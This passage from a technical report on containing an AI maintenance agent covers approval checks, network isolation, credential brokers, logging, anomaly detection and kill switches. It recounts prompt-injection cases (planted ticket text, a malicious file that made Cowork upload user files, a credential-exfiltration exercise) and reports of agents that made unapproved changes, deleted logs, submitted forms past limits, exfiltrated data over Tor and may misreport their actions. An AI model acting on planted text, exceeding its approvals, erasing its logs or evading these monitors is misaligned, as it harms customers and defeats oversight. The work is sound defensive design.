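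A hash of all the relevant files closes the gap, if someone can list them. When Hossen asked two coding agents to do this, their lists were complete in 59 of 62 runs, but two of the three incomplete lists were for a Terraform deployment and included no Terraform files. The shop should therefore use the deployment tool's record of the files or a list the team maintains, and let the gateway compute the hash.

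### One ticket from diagnosis to closed record

Suppose customers cannot pay on a busy evening. Under this design, the repair leaves the following records:

| Time | What happens | What each system stores |
|---|---|---|
| 20:10 | Support staff open ticket 4127 | Ticket system: the complaint and the affected service |
| 20:12 | The agent reads the ticket and logs, and finds that the load balancer is dropping healthy servers that take three seconds to reply | Log store: what the agent read, and for which ticket |
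| 20:16 | The agent requests a limit of five seconds | Change system: record 381 with the plan, the evidence and the undo step |
| 20:20 | A program outside the agent runs the preview and tries the limit on the test copy | Change system: the results, configuration version 57 and the plan's hash |
| 20:28 | The engineer on duty approves the plan | Change system: her name, the time and the signed hash |
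| 20:30 | The window opens and the agent receives its permission | Authorisation server: the token's number, its expiry and record 381 |
| 20:31 | All five checks pass and server 1 gets the new limit | Gateway: the call and the result of each check. Load balancer: version 58 |
| 21:40 | The health check passes and the other servers follow one at a time | Gateway: three more decisions. Load balancer: versions 59 to 61 |
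| 21:55 | A monitoring program confirms the limit and places test orders, and the authorisation server revokes the token | Change system: version 61 as the new baseline, record closed. Ticket system: the outcome and a link to record 381 |

The monitoring program, rather than the agent, closes the record because the agent's own report is weak evidence that the repair worked. The release program keeps a separate permission to restore the old limit. Without it, a refusal halfway through could leave the servers with different limits and no way to undo the change.

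### If the ticket contains instructions

Suppose the complaint in ticket 4127 includes a paragraph saying that the checkout has moved to a new address. What happens next depends on what the agent does with it:

- **It tries to edit the address immediately.** No approved record exists, so the second check refuses the call.
- **It requests a change of address.** The shop's policy rejects any address that isn't on its list, so the request never reaches an engineer.
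- **It waits for record 381 and then tries to edit the address.** The record is open, but the third check refuses because the plan contains only the time limit. Under Red Hat's sample script, an account with full rights on the load balancer could have made this edit.

If planted text, such as the false complaint about server 2, leads to a plausible request and the engineer approves it, the request passes all five checks. Only the engineer can prevent this, by comparing the complaint with the response times in the logs when she reviews the request.

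The agent must also be unable to edit the fields that grant it access. In Delinea's system, access linked to an incident ticket ends when the ticket leaves an approved state and resumes when the ticket returns to that state, so an agent that could change the ticket's state could restore its own access.

### If the target changes after approval

At 20:29, a colleague who hasn't seen record 381 adds a fifth server to the load balancer. The configuration is now version 58, but the plan requires version 57 before its first step. The fourth check rejects the edit, and the agent has to submit a new plan.

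Terraform, a program for managing cloud systems, has long had a similar check. It can save a plan to a file, and HashiCorp, its maker, tells users how to run "exactly these actions" later. According to a forum thread, *Question on "Error: Saved plan is stale"*, the file includes a serial number that increases whenever Terraform records a new state of the system. If the number has changed since the plan was saved, Terraform won't run the plan. But editing a server by hand doesn't change Terraform's record, so the plan still passes the check. To catch such edits, the shop's gateway should read the configuration directly from the load balancer.

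Even then, the fourth check covers only the facts that the plan lists. If the number of customers doubles after the approval and the plan doesn't mention traffic, the edit goes ahead. If the engineer withdraws her approval, the second check stops the edit, apart from any unexpired reservation.

The shop can't leave these checks to the agent. Santos-Grueiro told five models that they could make a change only while its approval and conditions still held, then altered the approval or a condition during the task. When the models weren't notified, GPT-5.6 Sol still made the unauthorised change in 25 of 36 runs and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 30. When they were notified, GPT-5.6 Sol made it in one run and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in none, but the small model Qwen2.5-7B still made it in 15. The test without notice is harsh, because the models had no way to discover some of the alterations. It is also realistic,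 because LangChain's approval feature and the OpenHands toolkit, both popular for building agents, don't reread the approval before they run an approved call.

In a second test, agents fixed a bug, and someone withdrew the approval before they published the result. When the release service checked only that the files were unchanged, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 published to the live system in all 12 runs. When it also checked the approval, no agent published to the live system, as expected from the design. In 11 of those 12 runs, the agent published to a test system instead, which its instructions allowed. The shop's instructions should also give the agent a permitted next step after a refusal, such as leaving the plan for the engineer.

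### If an outage calls for an emergency change

On Saturday evening, all four checkout servers stop responding. The agent can't declare an emergency, but the outside monitor's test orders fail, so the change system opens an emergency record and alerts the engineer on duty. She approves a range of actions that the team wrote in advance, which allows restarting the checkout service on any of the four servers, at most twice each, within 30 minutes.

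The first, second and fifth checks work as before. The third now compares each call with the range instead of an exact step. The fourth checks only whether test orders are still failing, because it can't require a fixed state when every restart changes the state. Once test orders succeed, the permission ends. The change board reviews the record on Monday.

None of the checks can verify that a restart is the right remedy. If the database has failed, the restarts won't help and may lose payments in progress. An attacker who overloads the checkout could also trigger the emergency record, but the agent would still be limited to eight restarts.

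If the outage also affects the change system, the gateway can't find an approved record and refuses everything. The engineer therefore needs a separate emergency account that works without the change system, and the agent must have no way to reach that account's password. She writes the change record afterwards.

In Delinea's incident route, an administrator can set the access time to between one and 24 hours. For an agent that restarts a service in a minute, even the one-hour minimum leaves plenty of time for other actions.

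### Exact plans and bounded ranges

The emergency record uses a range because nobody has time to approve each restart. The shop could approve ordinary changes in the same way:

| | Exact plan | Bounded range |
|---|---|---|
| What the engineer approves | Two seconds to five on servers 1 to 4, in that order | Any limit from two to five seconds on any of the four servers, up to eight edits |
| The agent finds that four seconds is enough | It needs a new approval | It can continue |
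| Someone edits another part of the configuration | The gateway refuses | The agent can continue if the range's conditions still hold |
| Planted text misleads the agent after approval | It can only run or abandon the plan | It can do anything within the range |

An exact plan causes delays when the agent has to replan. Suppose a repair has four steps, and each attempt at a step has a 20% chance of failing for a reason the plan didn't foresee. The plan runs unchanged only 41% of the time (0.8⁴). If every failure requires a new approval for the remaining steps, the repair needs two approvals on average. At 12 minutes each, as in the example, customers wait an average of 24 minutes for approvals. The checks themselves add very little delay. Santos-Grueiro's prototype added less than a millisecond on average, compared with a simpler authorisation check, to operations that took about 50 milliseconds.

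A range avoids most of these delays, but the engineer has to accept the worst action it allows. If the limit on each of four servers can be any whole number of seconds from two to five, there are 256 possible combinations. One is the mix of old and new limits that lets a slow database push all customers onto a single server. The exact plan also passes through this combination, but only until the health check ends, while the range would allow the agent to leave the servers that way.

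Approving a range works well for familiar repairs that the shop can undo in seconds, but a new checkout address needs an exact plan. For changes in between, the engineer can specify the tool and the target and leave only the value open.

### What exists and what is inferred

None of the products described above applies all five checks to an AI agent. The parts are at different stages:

| Part | Status |
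|---|---|
| Access that opens and closes with a change record or incident ticket | Established products |
| Releases that wait for a designated reviewer | Established practice |
| Exact execution of a saved plan, with a check on the recorded state | Established practice in Terraform |
| An agent with read access that borrows permissions for one operation | Existing product |
| Reservations for one exact action | Research prototype |
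| A hash of every file that a plan reads | Research prototype |
| All five checks in one rule, tied to an agent's change record | Design inference |
| An emergency range that ends when test orders succeed | Design inference |

The arrangement is feasible because its parts are already established. Nobody has yet measured whether the combination reduces harmful changes by agents, or how often it blocks a good repair.

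### When the action reaches another organisation

The design assumes that the shop controls the change system, the gateway and the target. Suppose the slow payments come from the shop's payment provider, and the fix is to set a longer time limit in the shop's account there. The provider can check that the request carries a valid credential. It can't see record 381, so it doesn't know who approved the change, what the plan was or whether the approval is still valid.

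The shop's gateway can still apply the first three checks and count uses before it sends the request. But the provider may change the setting at any time, so the fourth check is reliable only if the provider accepts conditional requests, such as "set the limit to five seconds if the configuration is still version 12". The provider's credential may also allow much more than this one edit, and anyone who obtains it can bypass both the gateway and the change record.

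New standards solve part of the problem. NIST mentions the Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant, an emerging extension of OAuth that lets one organisation's login system confirm a user's identity to another organisation's service. The provider would then know who is behind the request, but not whether the shop has approved the change. A signed reservation could carry that information if both companies agreed on its format and the provider trusted the shop's signature and kept track of used reservations. Santos-Grueiro tested reservations between separate services, but not between companies with different policies and interests.

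Until such agreements exist, the agent should prepare the request, and an engineer should submit it through the provider's process. The shop's record can include the provider's reference number and confirmation. If the provider can't promise to restore the old setting, the record should include this before anyone approves the change.

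## Restricting what an agent can reach over the network

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that an agent with a command line and unrestricted outbound access can bypass higher-level controls. The shop's tool gateway is one such control, so the shop also needs network rules that make the gateway the agent's only route to the four systems.

The usual method is microsegmentation, which divides a network into small zones with explicit rules for every connection between them. *Pro-ZD* (2026) explains that a distributed virtual firewall enforces these rules at each zone, rather than only at the edge of the company network. *Micro-Segmentation Anomaly Detection in Zero-Trust Software-Defined Network Fabrics* (2026) cites a comparison by Basta and colleagues, who found segmented networks significantly less vulnerable to attack than flat ones, where machines can contact one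 another freely.

### An isolated runtime with no default way out

An agent's runtime is the environment in which its harness and any scripts run. A container separates a program's files and processes from those in other containers, but all containers on a machine share its kernel, the core of the operating system. A kernel bug can therefore affect all of them, which is why *Tracekit Box* (2026) gives each job its own small virtual machine. The shop could run the harness in a container, since it has reviewed that code, and run scripts written by the model in a virtual machine.

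An agent that runs entirely inside a virtual machine can't work when the machine fails to start. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes this problem in Cowork, the company's desktop agent for office work. Anthropic moved the agent's loop outside the virtual machine and left code execution inside. The same split suits the shop, because a loop running outside can still wake an engineer when the virtual machine fails. Isolation also prevents companies' security software from monitoring activity inside Cowork's virtual machine, so administrators have to retrieve its event logs afterwards.

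Restricting network access leaves people with less to approve. Anthropic gave Claude Code a sandbox that allows edits in the project folder but blocks network access by default, and permission prompts fell by 84%.

A machine uses its default route to send traffic to any address it has no specific rule for, and that route usually leads to the internet. The agent's runtime should have no default route. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a design for agents on the container system Kubernetes, first blocks all traffic in both directions. It then permits name lookups, the agent gateway and a short list of outside hosts, typically just the model provider. The list identifies hosts by name because their numerical addresses change. *Permission Denied* (2026), which tests coding agents in locked-down environments, requires all outbound traffic to go through a proxy, a program that forwards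 permitted requests. A firewall rule rejects any traffic that tries to bypass the proxy, including traffic from programs the agent has started.

The rules have to cover internal addresses too, because many internal services trust any caller inside the network. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (2026) recommends blocking private addresses, administrative services and cloud metadata services unless the agent clearly needs them. A metadata service can give credentials to programs on a cloud machine.

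### The maintenance agent's connections

The shop can list every connection the agent's work requires and block the rest. In this version, the gateway passes permitted calls to four tool servers, which are small programs that each operate one system and hold the credential for it.

| Source | Destination | Purpose | Allowed operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harness | Model provider, through a proxy | Get the agent's next step | Send model requests from the shop's account |
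| Harness | Authorisation server | Obtain tokens | Request a token for the current task |
| Harness | Tool gateway | Use tools | Submit tool calls |
| Harness | Script sandbox | Analyse log extracts | Send a script and receive its output |
| Script sandbox | None | None | None |
| Tool gateway | Four tool servers | Pass on calls | Forward calls that the policy allows |
| Ticket tool | Ticket system | Read complaints | Read |
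| Log tool | Log store | Find faults | Search and read |
| Load balancer tool | Load balancer's settings | Change rotation or the time limit | Read settings and make permitted edits |
| Restart tool | Four checkout servers | Repair a service | Restart that service |
| Load balancer | Four checkout servers | Serve customers | Forward customers' requests and send test requests |

An ordinary firewall can enforce only the first two columns. The gateway, the proxy or the destination has to enforce the last one.

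The load balancer's row protects customers if the gateway wrongly lets the agent change the checkout address. The load balancer would try to forward customers to the attacker's machine, the network would block the connection, and the checkout would fail without revealing card details. The row wouldn't help if the load balancer instead redirected customers' browsers to the new address.

Each destination should also check who is calling. Mutual TLS (Transport Layer Security) requires both sides to present certificates, whereas usually only the website proves its identity when a browser opens it over TLS. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies recommend mutual TLS for every call between agents and from agents to services. The shop can use its SPIFFE certificates for this. The log store can then reject every caller except the log tool, including callers in the same zone.

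The agencies also recommend separate domains for high-risk agents. In one hypothetical scenario, an attacker compromises a scheduling component in a customer support agent, then moves on to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds because the environment is poorly segmented. If the shop later installs a refund agent, it needs its own zone, with no route to or from the maintenance agent. Within the maintenance agent's part of the network, read-only tools belong in a different zone from tools that make changes.

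### What a compromised tool could still reach

Suppose an update to the log tool contains malicious code. The tool can contact only the log store, but it can read everything its credential permits there, including any password that someone has logged by mistake. It has no direct route for sending the password to an attacker, but it can answer the gateway's next request with false entries or planted instructions, which the agent will read. No firewall can prevent this, because the answers travel over a connection that the shop needs. If they mislead the agent, the gateway's policy still limits what the agent can do.

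A compromised load balancer tool is more dangerous because it sits behind the gateway and has a credential for making edits. It could take all four servers out of rotation without going through the gateway. Only a limit in the load balancer itself, such as a minimum of three healthy servers, would stop it.

### Where familiar network rules are too coarse

Permitting a domain can let an agent reach an attacker's account there, because one domain can host many customers' accounts. Anthropic's Cowork agent has to contact the company's API, so the API's domain was on its outbound allow list. An outside party reported a case to Anthropic in which a malicious file in a user's folder contained hidden instructions and an attacker's API key. The agent used the key to upload the user's files to the attacker's account, and the network proxy allowed the upload because the domain was on the list.

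Anthropic now considers each entry on an allow list a "capability grant", because the entry permits every function available at that domain. It added a proxy that accepts only requests carrying the session token of Cowork's own virtual machine. The shop could similarly require model requests to use its own account, but it would need a suitable check for every shared service. Such checks can also fail. Anthropic found that its standard isolation software held up but the allow-list proxy it had built itself failed.

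An approved service may also forward data. If the shop lets the harness post alerts in a workplace chat that can forward messages by email, the firewall detects only a connection to the chat service. The shop can permit one function with a fixed recipient, switch off forwarding and keep log extracts out of the alerts. Engineers then receive less information, and someone has to review the settings whenever the vendor adds a function. For software downloads, the shop can replace the outside service with an internal copy. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes sandboxes that fetch packages from internal mirrors or selected snapshots, although some traffic still reaches outside services. The shop has to keep its copy up to date, since an old one may lack recent security fixes.

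When traffic is encrypted, a firewall can often see the host's name but not whether the program is reading a page or uploading a file. An inspecting proxy can decrypt each request, check it and encrypt it again. *Avalon-M1* (2026), a paper on training a model in sandboxes, describes a proxy with rules for the host, the path and the type of request. In audit mode, the proxy only logs the requests it would have refused, which would help the shop find missing rules before it starts blocking requests.

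An inspecting proxy takes work to install because programs have to trust its certificate. The Beam developers had to add the proxy's certificate to several lists of trusted certificates and configure common package managers to use it. Programs that accept only a particular certificate stop working. The proxy also handles passwords and customer data in readable form, so an attacker who breaks into it could read them.

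An agent doing web research needs to reach sites that nobody can list beforehand. *Building Browser Agents* (2025) recommends strict allow lists for narrow tasks, such as moving customer data between two named systems. Such a list would stop the maintenance agent from looking up an unfamiliar error message. A longer list isn't a good solution either. The one in *Permission Denied* has 205 domains, and an agent can use any function those sites offer unless another control restricts it.

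The shop could give this work to a separate research agent with web access but no secrets and no route to internal systems. A program would remove customers' details from the error message before passing it to the research agent, which would return fixed fields, such as the affected version and a suggested remedy. The removed details may have been needed to identify the fault. The suggested remedy may also be wrong or planted, so the maintenance agent has to treat it as cautiously as a ticket.

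*Containing the Autonomous Operator* allows an agent occasional internet access through an inspecting proxy, after approval. At night, the agent has to wait for an engineer to approve it. When access ends, the proxy also has to close any open connections. The *Avalon-M1* proxy does this before it reports that a new policy is in force.

### Keeping secrets away from the agent

In February 2026, during an internal security exercise at Anthropic, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked routine but told the agent to send cloud credentials to an outside address. The agent did so in 24 of 25 runs. Because the instruction came from the legitimate user, a filter looking for suspicious text in files or web pages would not have helped. Anthropic concludes that only limits on file access and outbound connections would have worked.

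A credential broker lets an agent use a secret without seeing it. *Caging the Agents* (2026), a design for healthcare, puts the broker in a container beside the agent. The agent sends a request without a key, and the broker adds the key and forwards the request to a permitted destination. *Tracekit Box* gives the agent a placeholder. A proxy outside the virtual machine replaces the placeholder with the real secret, but only for specified hosts. The proxy also removes the secret from any reply.

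Anyone who controls the agent can still misuse the key through the broker. *CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) therefore restricts the agent to specific actions, such as web requests with a fixed structure. The paper describes a prototype and a plan for evaluating it. In the shop's system, the tool servers act as brokers, and the gateway's policy limits which actions the agent can request.

### Agyn as a worked design

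Agyn, the platform that Benkovich and Valkov presented in May 2026, combines several of these measures. When a message arrives for an agent that isn't running, the platform sets it up as follows:

1. It creates a pod, a group of containers that run together on Kubernetes, and gives the agent its own certificate.
2. The agent runs in the main container. Each MCP server runs in a separate container, with its own files and processes.
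3. The platform gives each secret only to the container that needs it, usually one with a tool, and never to the agent's container.
4. The agent reaches other services through OpenZiti, an overlay network, which is a virtual network on top of the ordinary one. Mutual TLS establishes the agent's identity before any application code runs, and access rules limit it to the services it needs.
5. The platform's gateway passes this identity on, so that every later service knows which agent made the request.

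When the agent stops, the platform deletes its network identity. A separate permission system controls which people can configure or use each agent.

At the shop, the load balancer's password would be in the load balancer tool's container. A planted ticket couldn't make the agent read the password from the agent's own files, because the password wouldn't be there.

The containers in a pod still share the loopback interface, which lets programs on the same machine connect to each other. A compromised log tool couldn't read the load balancer tool's files, but it could try to send that tool a request. Benkovich and Valkov also describe a network identity for each agent, not each tool, so a compromised tool might be able to use the agent's access to other services. The shop should therefore run the load balancer tool outside the agent's pod and have it accept only the gateway's certificate.

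Benkovich and Valkov claim that under this design even a compromised model can't leak credentials or reach unauthorised services, but they report no tests of its security or speed. Their evaluation is a table comparing Agyn's features with those of four other platforms. Agyn gets a tick in all seven categories, but a dash for a competitor can mean either partial support or unknown status. The code is public, so others could test the design. Unfinished work includes narrower rules for who may connect to each service that an agent exposes, and a hard limit on spending.

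### Anthropic's guide and the case for removing capabilities

In May 2026 Anthropic published a guide for organisations that deploy agents. Its main design test, according to jc-aiwiki's notes *Zero Trust for AI Agents*, is whether a control makes an attack impossible or only tedious. The guide argues that it is no longer enough to slow an attacker down with rate limits, unusual port numbers or codes sent by text message, because an automated attacker is patient and pays almost nothing per attempt. It recommends controls that remove a capability instead, such as credentials tied to a piece of hardware and "network paths that do not exist". Giving the log tool no route to the load balancer would remove a capability, while limiting it to ten connections an hour would only slow an attacker down.

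A simple calculation shows why this matters. If each attempt costs an attacker *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the average cost of one success is

$$\frac{c}{p}$$

At $0.10 per attempt and a success rate of 0.1%, each success costs an attacker $100 on average. An obstacle that makes success ten times rarer raises this to $1,000, which is still cheap if the attacker gets the shop's card details. If there is no network route, the success rate for that path is zero. Anthropic reports that, in tests, prompt injection attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt, but 5–6% of the time after 100 attempts that adapted to earlier results.

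*Zero Trust, Zero Citations*, a critical review, calls the test the most useful part of the guide but notes that attackers also have to pay for their models. Friction can therefore protect something worth less to an attacker than *c*/*p*. The review also criticises the guide for naming no authors or sources and for errors in its history of zero trust.

The guide lists expiring tokens among the strong controls, but they don't pass the test, because an attacker can still use a token before it expires. Friction is also useful against accidents. A limit of two restarts per server doesn't prevent a wrong restart, but it stops an agent from mistakenly restarting a server hundreds of times.

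According to Pomerium's *Understanding Anthropic's Zero Trust for AI Agents Guide* (2026), Anthropic's guide treats network segmentation as only a backstop. The main control is for each service to accept only the callers that its policy names, because otherwise an attacker who gets past a network boundary can continue. Gary Barlet of Illumio gave the network a larger role at an event in December 2026, where MeriTalk reports that he urged agencies to authorise connections to specific data sources and block all others at the network level. Pomerium sells identity-based access and Illumio sells segmentation, so each has a commercial interest in the control it emphasises. The shop needs both controls, because checks by the receiving service protect the shop's internal systems but can't stop the agent from sending data to an attacker's server, which will accept any caller.

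Sources give different names for the guide's three tiers of controls. The announcement, Anthropic's *Zero Trust for AI agents* (2026), calls them Foundation, Advanced and Optimized. Pomerium and Identity Defined Security Alliance's *Enforcing Anthropic's Zero Trust for AI Agents Framework* call them Foundation, Enterprise and Advanced. The guide itself probably uses the second set, since Pomerium quotes a sentence from it in which Advanced is expected "to become Enterprise standard". The free PDF can't confirm this because, according to jc-aiwiki, it contains only eight of the guide's 34 pages and ends before the section on tiers.

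In Pomerium's summary, the lowest tier requires identity-based isolation, and the middle tier adds a separate sandbox for each agent. The highest tier adds confidential computing, which uses hardware to protect data while a program is processing it. The maintenance agent can edit a live load balancer, so the middle tier is a reasonable target for it.

Leaving out a network route protects the shop only if the connection is actually impossible. In 2026, AI developers disclosed that they had wrongly left some test systems connected to the internet. In the tests in *Permission Denied*, a program checks the environment before the agent starts, and if a required check fails, the system discards the environment and creates a new one. The shop could take a similar precaution before each night shift by trying several forbidden connections, such as one from the script sandbox to an outside address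 and one from the log tool to the load balancer. If any of them succeeds, the agent shouldn't start.

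## Recording, detecting and stopping agent activity

Narrow permissions and network rules limit the harm the maintenance agent can do, but some harmful actions will still get through. The shop then has to notice them, stop the agent and work out what happened. It can't work out what happened unless it was already keeping the right records.

### What a log entry should contain

An ordinary access log might show only that the maintenance agent edited the load balancer at 20:31. An investigator also needs to know why the agent made the edit and why the gateway allowed it. For the first step of change record 381, which raised the time limit on server 1, a full entry could look like this:

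| Field | Entry | What it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Time and call number | 20:31:07, call 90417 | Which entry in the load balancer's own log belongs to this call? |
| Agent and version | Maintenance agent, definition 14 | Which model, instructions and tools were in use? |
| Party represented | The online shop, under its standing mandate | Whose authority did the agent use? |
| Task | Ticket 4127 | What was the agent supposed to be doing? |
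| Policy decision | Allowed under policy version 23, with four healthy servers | Which rule allowed the call, and on what facts? |
| Exact parameters | Time limit, server 1, from 2 to 5 seconds | What did the agent ask for? |
| Result | Success, configuration 57 became 58 | What changed? |
| Change record | 381, with the hash of the plan | Who approved the change, and did the call match the plan? |

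Infosecurity Magazine's *Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer* recommends recording the policy version and the relevant inputs with each decision. If the gateway allowed a server to be removed because it had counted four healthy servers when there were three, the error was in the count. Without a record of that count, an investigator might rewrite the rule even though it was correct.

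The gateway should write part of the log entry before it sends the call and the rest when the reply arrives. If the connection fails in between, an investigator can see from the unfinished entry that the edit may have taken place. The gateway should also log refused calls, since a run of refusals may be the earliest sign that planted text has misled the agent.

A list of tool calls doesn't show what the agent had read. SC Media's *How to Build an AI Agent Incident Response Program* calls for six kinds of evidence: the prompt and its context, the available tools, the actions and decisions, the delegated authority, the output and where it went, and the configuration. The shop can use the same call numbers to file the tickets and log extracts that the agent read. These records may contain customers' details or a password that someone logged by mistake, so the harness should mask secrets, and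 few people should have access to the rest.

### Logs that the agent cannot write

The patching agent in the Australian Signals Directorate's example deleted the firewall logs because its permissions allowed it to. An agent with that permission can erase records of its own mistakes. Each of the shop's four systems should therefore log the requests it receives and immediately copy every entry to a separate store where the agent has no write access. The systems should be able to add entries to that store but not change existing ones.

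Operators can also compare the two separate logs to find problems that one log alone would not show. If the load balancer recorded an edit but the gateway has no call with that number, someone bypassed the gateway. If the gateway recorded a successful edit that is missing from the load balancer's log, one of the logs is incomplete or false.

An attack can go unnoticed even when the logs are genuine. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that when an attacker works through a trusted agent, the audit logs appear legitimate, which delays detection. The load balancer would record the redirected checkout as a valid edit by an authorised agent. Only comparing that entry with the ticket and the change records would show that nobody in the company had asked for the edit.

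An agent's explanation of an action comes from the same model that chose the action, so it isn't independent evidence. Text that misled the agent into making an edit can also shape its account of that edit. The account can be wrong even when there is no attacker. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes tests at Anthropic in which Claude Haiku 4.5 had to fill in web forms but stop before the final submission. It submitted several by mistake because it expected another confirmation page. An agent that makes this error may report that it stopped in time, while the website's log shows that the form was submitted. The explanation is still useful as a lead, because if the agent attributes an edit to ticket 4127, the investigator knows which ticket to read.

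### Fixed rules and unusual behaviour

A fixed rule raises an alert whenever a particular event occurs. The shop could set one for any load balancer edit without an open change record, and another for any use of the agent's certificate from an unfamiliar machine. It could also plant a fake password in a file the agent has no reason to open. Security teams call such bait a canary (unrelated to a canary release). Since the password has no legitimate use, any attempt to log in with it is a strong sign of trouble.

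Other detectors learn what an agent usually does and report departures from it. Suppose the maintenance agent normally makes 20 to 40 calls per ticket, nearly all to read logs. If it makes 200 calls for one ticket, the detector raises an alert even though the policy allowed every call. This method can find problems that nobody wrote a rule for. During an evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, an agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project. The institute's monitoring detected unusual data leaving the test system through the anonymity network Tor, and the team contained the incident within an hour, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

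A detector that looks for unusual behaviour can flag harmless work and miss harmful actions. A rare database fault may well require 200 calls, while redirecting the checkout takes one edit. The Australian Signals Directorate similarly says that detectors tuned to normal behaviour can miss agents with false identities until a confirmed anomaly appears. Normal behaviour also changes whenever the shop installs a new model or gives the agent a new tool. The detector therefore needs a record of each release, or it will report the new version's ordinary work as suspicious.

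According to SC Media, with both methods, narrow detection rules miss new kinds of failure, while broad ones produce more alerts than staff can handle. It advises companies to send records of agents' actions to the security tools they already use, because nobody watches a second console.

### Why most alerts are wrong

Harmful calls are rare, so even a good detector raises mostly false alarms. Suppose a large company's agents make 100,000 calls a day, of which 10 are harmful. A detector that catches 90% of the harmful calls and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones would flag 9 harmful calls and about 1,000 harmless ones each day.

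It catches nine harmful calls and misses one. It also flags 1% of the other 99,990 calls, which is about 1,000 false alarms. The probability that an alert is right is

$$P(\text{harmful} \mid \text{alert}) = \frac{9}{9 + 1{,}000} \approx 0.9\%$$

Spending five minutes on each alert would take 84 hours of work a day. Raising the detection rate to 100% would add only one correct alert, while cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1% would remove about 900 wrong ones, so reducing false alarms usually helps more.

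It also helps to look where harm is more likely. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, Anthropic's search turned up four incidents, all in tests built by the same outside partner. A detector with a 1% false alarm rate would have flagged 4.8 million of those transcripts. Three of the incidents had already come to light in July, in a review of the cybersecurity tests alone. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) puts that review at more than 141,000 runs, or roughly one incident in 47,000 runs, compared with one in 120 million for the larger search. (These are not rates per call, since one run can contain many calls.)

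The company in the example can do the same by running its detector only on the 2,000 calls that change something. If all ten harmful calls are among them, the detector still catches nine and raises about 20 false alarms, so almost a third of its alerts are correct.

### What an alert should stop

If each of the 1,009 alerts shut down every agent, the company's agents would stop about once every 86 seconds, with 111 unnecessary stops for each harmful call caught. Automatic shutdown is therefore worthwhile only if a harmful call costs the company more than 111 times as much as an unnecessary stop. That may be true if a stop delays one repair by a few minutes, but it is unlikely if a stop takes the checkout offline.

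The response should depend on how reliable the alert is and how much the stop would disrupt. If someone uses the fake password, the shop can revoke the agent's access immediately. If the agent makes an unusual number of calls, the gateway can pause that ticket, restrict the agent to read-only access and alert an engineer. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a fairly narrow automatic response to models that try to escape a test environment or unexpectedly get internet access. When a classifier flags an attempt, the system blocks the tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

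Companies that can't tell which agent caused a problem may have to shut down the whole system. Japan's AI safety institute (Japan AISI) warns that not seeing an incident's scope clearly can lead to excessive system-wide suspension. An attacker could also submit a strange ticket to trigger a sensitive alarm and stop the shop's night repairs, so the shop still needs an engineer on call.

### How to revoke an agent's access

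A kill switch is a control that stops an agent at once. Ending the harness program isn't enough, because other systems may still accept the agent's tokens and a script it started may still be running. The shop's switch should begin a procedure with six parts:

1. **Stop new actions.** The gateway refuses every call from the agent.
2. **Withdraw credentials.** The authorisation server revokes the agent's access and refresh tokens, and the team deletes its registration so that its certificate can't renew. The team also replaces any key the agent may have seen.
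3. **End sessions.** Each system closes the connections that the agent has already opened. A system that checks credentials only at login would otherwise leave them open.
4. **Stop sub-agents.** The harness ends every sub-agent, script and scheduled job that the agent started, and the authorisation server revokes their tokens too.
5. **Preserve evidence.** The team freezes the agent's runtime and copies its files and memory before anyone deletes them.
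6. **Repair affected systems.** An engineer uses the logs to find what the agent changed, and then restores or offsets it.

A program can carry out the first four parts at the same time, within seconds. The fourth can destroy evidence if it deletes a sub-agent's files, so the program should suspend processes rather than erase them.

The US cybersecurity agency CISA had to do much of this in May 2026, after a contractor's public code repository exposed keys to its cloud systems. *CISA Shares Cyber Incident Lessons to Strengthen Federal Network Defense* (Bennet, 2026) reports that CISA took the repository out of public view, preserved a copy, took its development environment offline, reset the credentials and revoked the responsible person's access. Replacing the keys took longer than CISA expected because its systems had so many connections to its partners' systems. According to *CISA folds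 its own hard-won lessons into coordinated vulnerability disclosure guidance* (Help Net Security, 2026), the agency also lost time early in the response because it had no plan for cloud incidents and had to write one.

No AI agent was involved, but an agent's credentials can be just as scattered. Saul (2026), who heads the incident response team for AWS customers, recommends listing every key, service account and delegation token before an incident. He also wants companies to work out in advance what they can isolate without breaking production, and what harm doing nothing would cause.

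The agent may also have left something behind that works without its credentials. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by a co-founder of the security vendor Mitiga, suggests looking for new app authorisations, automatic notifications to outside addresses and notes for other agents. The shop's team should read the agent's saved memory before starting a new version that uses it.

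The engineer on duty should be able to use the kill switch without asking anyone, but restarting the agent should need approval. The agent must have no access to the switch, and the team should practise using it on the test copy.

### How many actions get through

The number of actions an agent can still take after someone decides to stop it is its rate of work multiplied by the time until its access ends:

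$$N = r \times t$$

When receiving systems check a token's signature and expiry themselves, without contacting the authorisation server, nobody can revoke the token before it expires. Suppose an agent performs 20 actions a minute using a token valid for 15 minutes. If the agent has just received the token when someone decides to stop it, it can perform up to 300 more actions. If the decision comes at a random point in the token's life, the average is 150.

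If the gateway checks every request against its current list of revoked access, and a new entry takes five seconds to reach the gateway, about two actions get through. The one-hour certificate is a greater risk than the token because any system that accepts the certificate alone would allow up to 1,200 actions.

These figures include only actions taken after the decision to stop the agent. If nobody notices the problem for ten minutes, the agent takes another 200 actions before that decision, and the totals become 500 and 202. If detection takes hours, the difference between the two methods of revocation hardly matters.

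### Shared security signals

Some systems can't check each request with the shop's authorisation server, for example because another company runs them. The shop can send those systems a warning instead. The OpenID Foundation's Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP) defines standard messages for this, and its Shared Signals Framework defines how to deliver them.

Suppose an outside company runs the shop's log search and opens a one-hour session for the maintenance agent at 2:00. At 2:10 the engineer uses the kill switch. The shop's authorisation server sends the company a signed message that it has revoked the session. The company verifies the signature and closes the session. Without the message, the session would have lasted another 50 minutes. CAEP also has messages for changes such as a replaced credential or a device that no longer meets the security rules.

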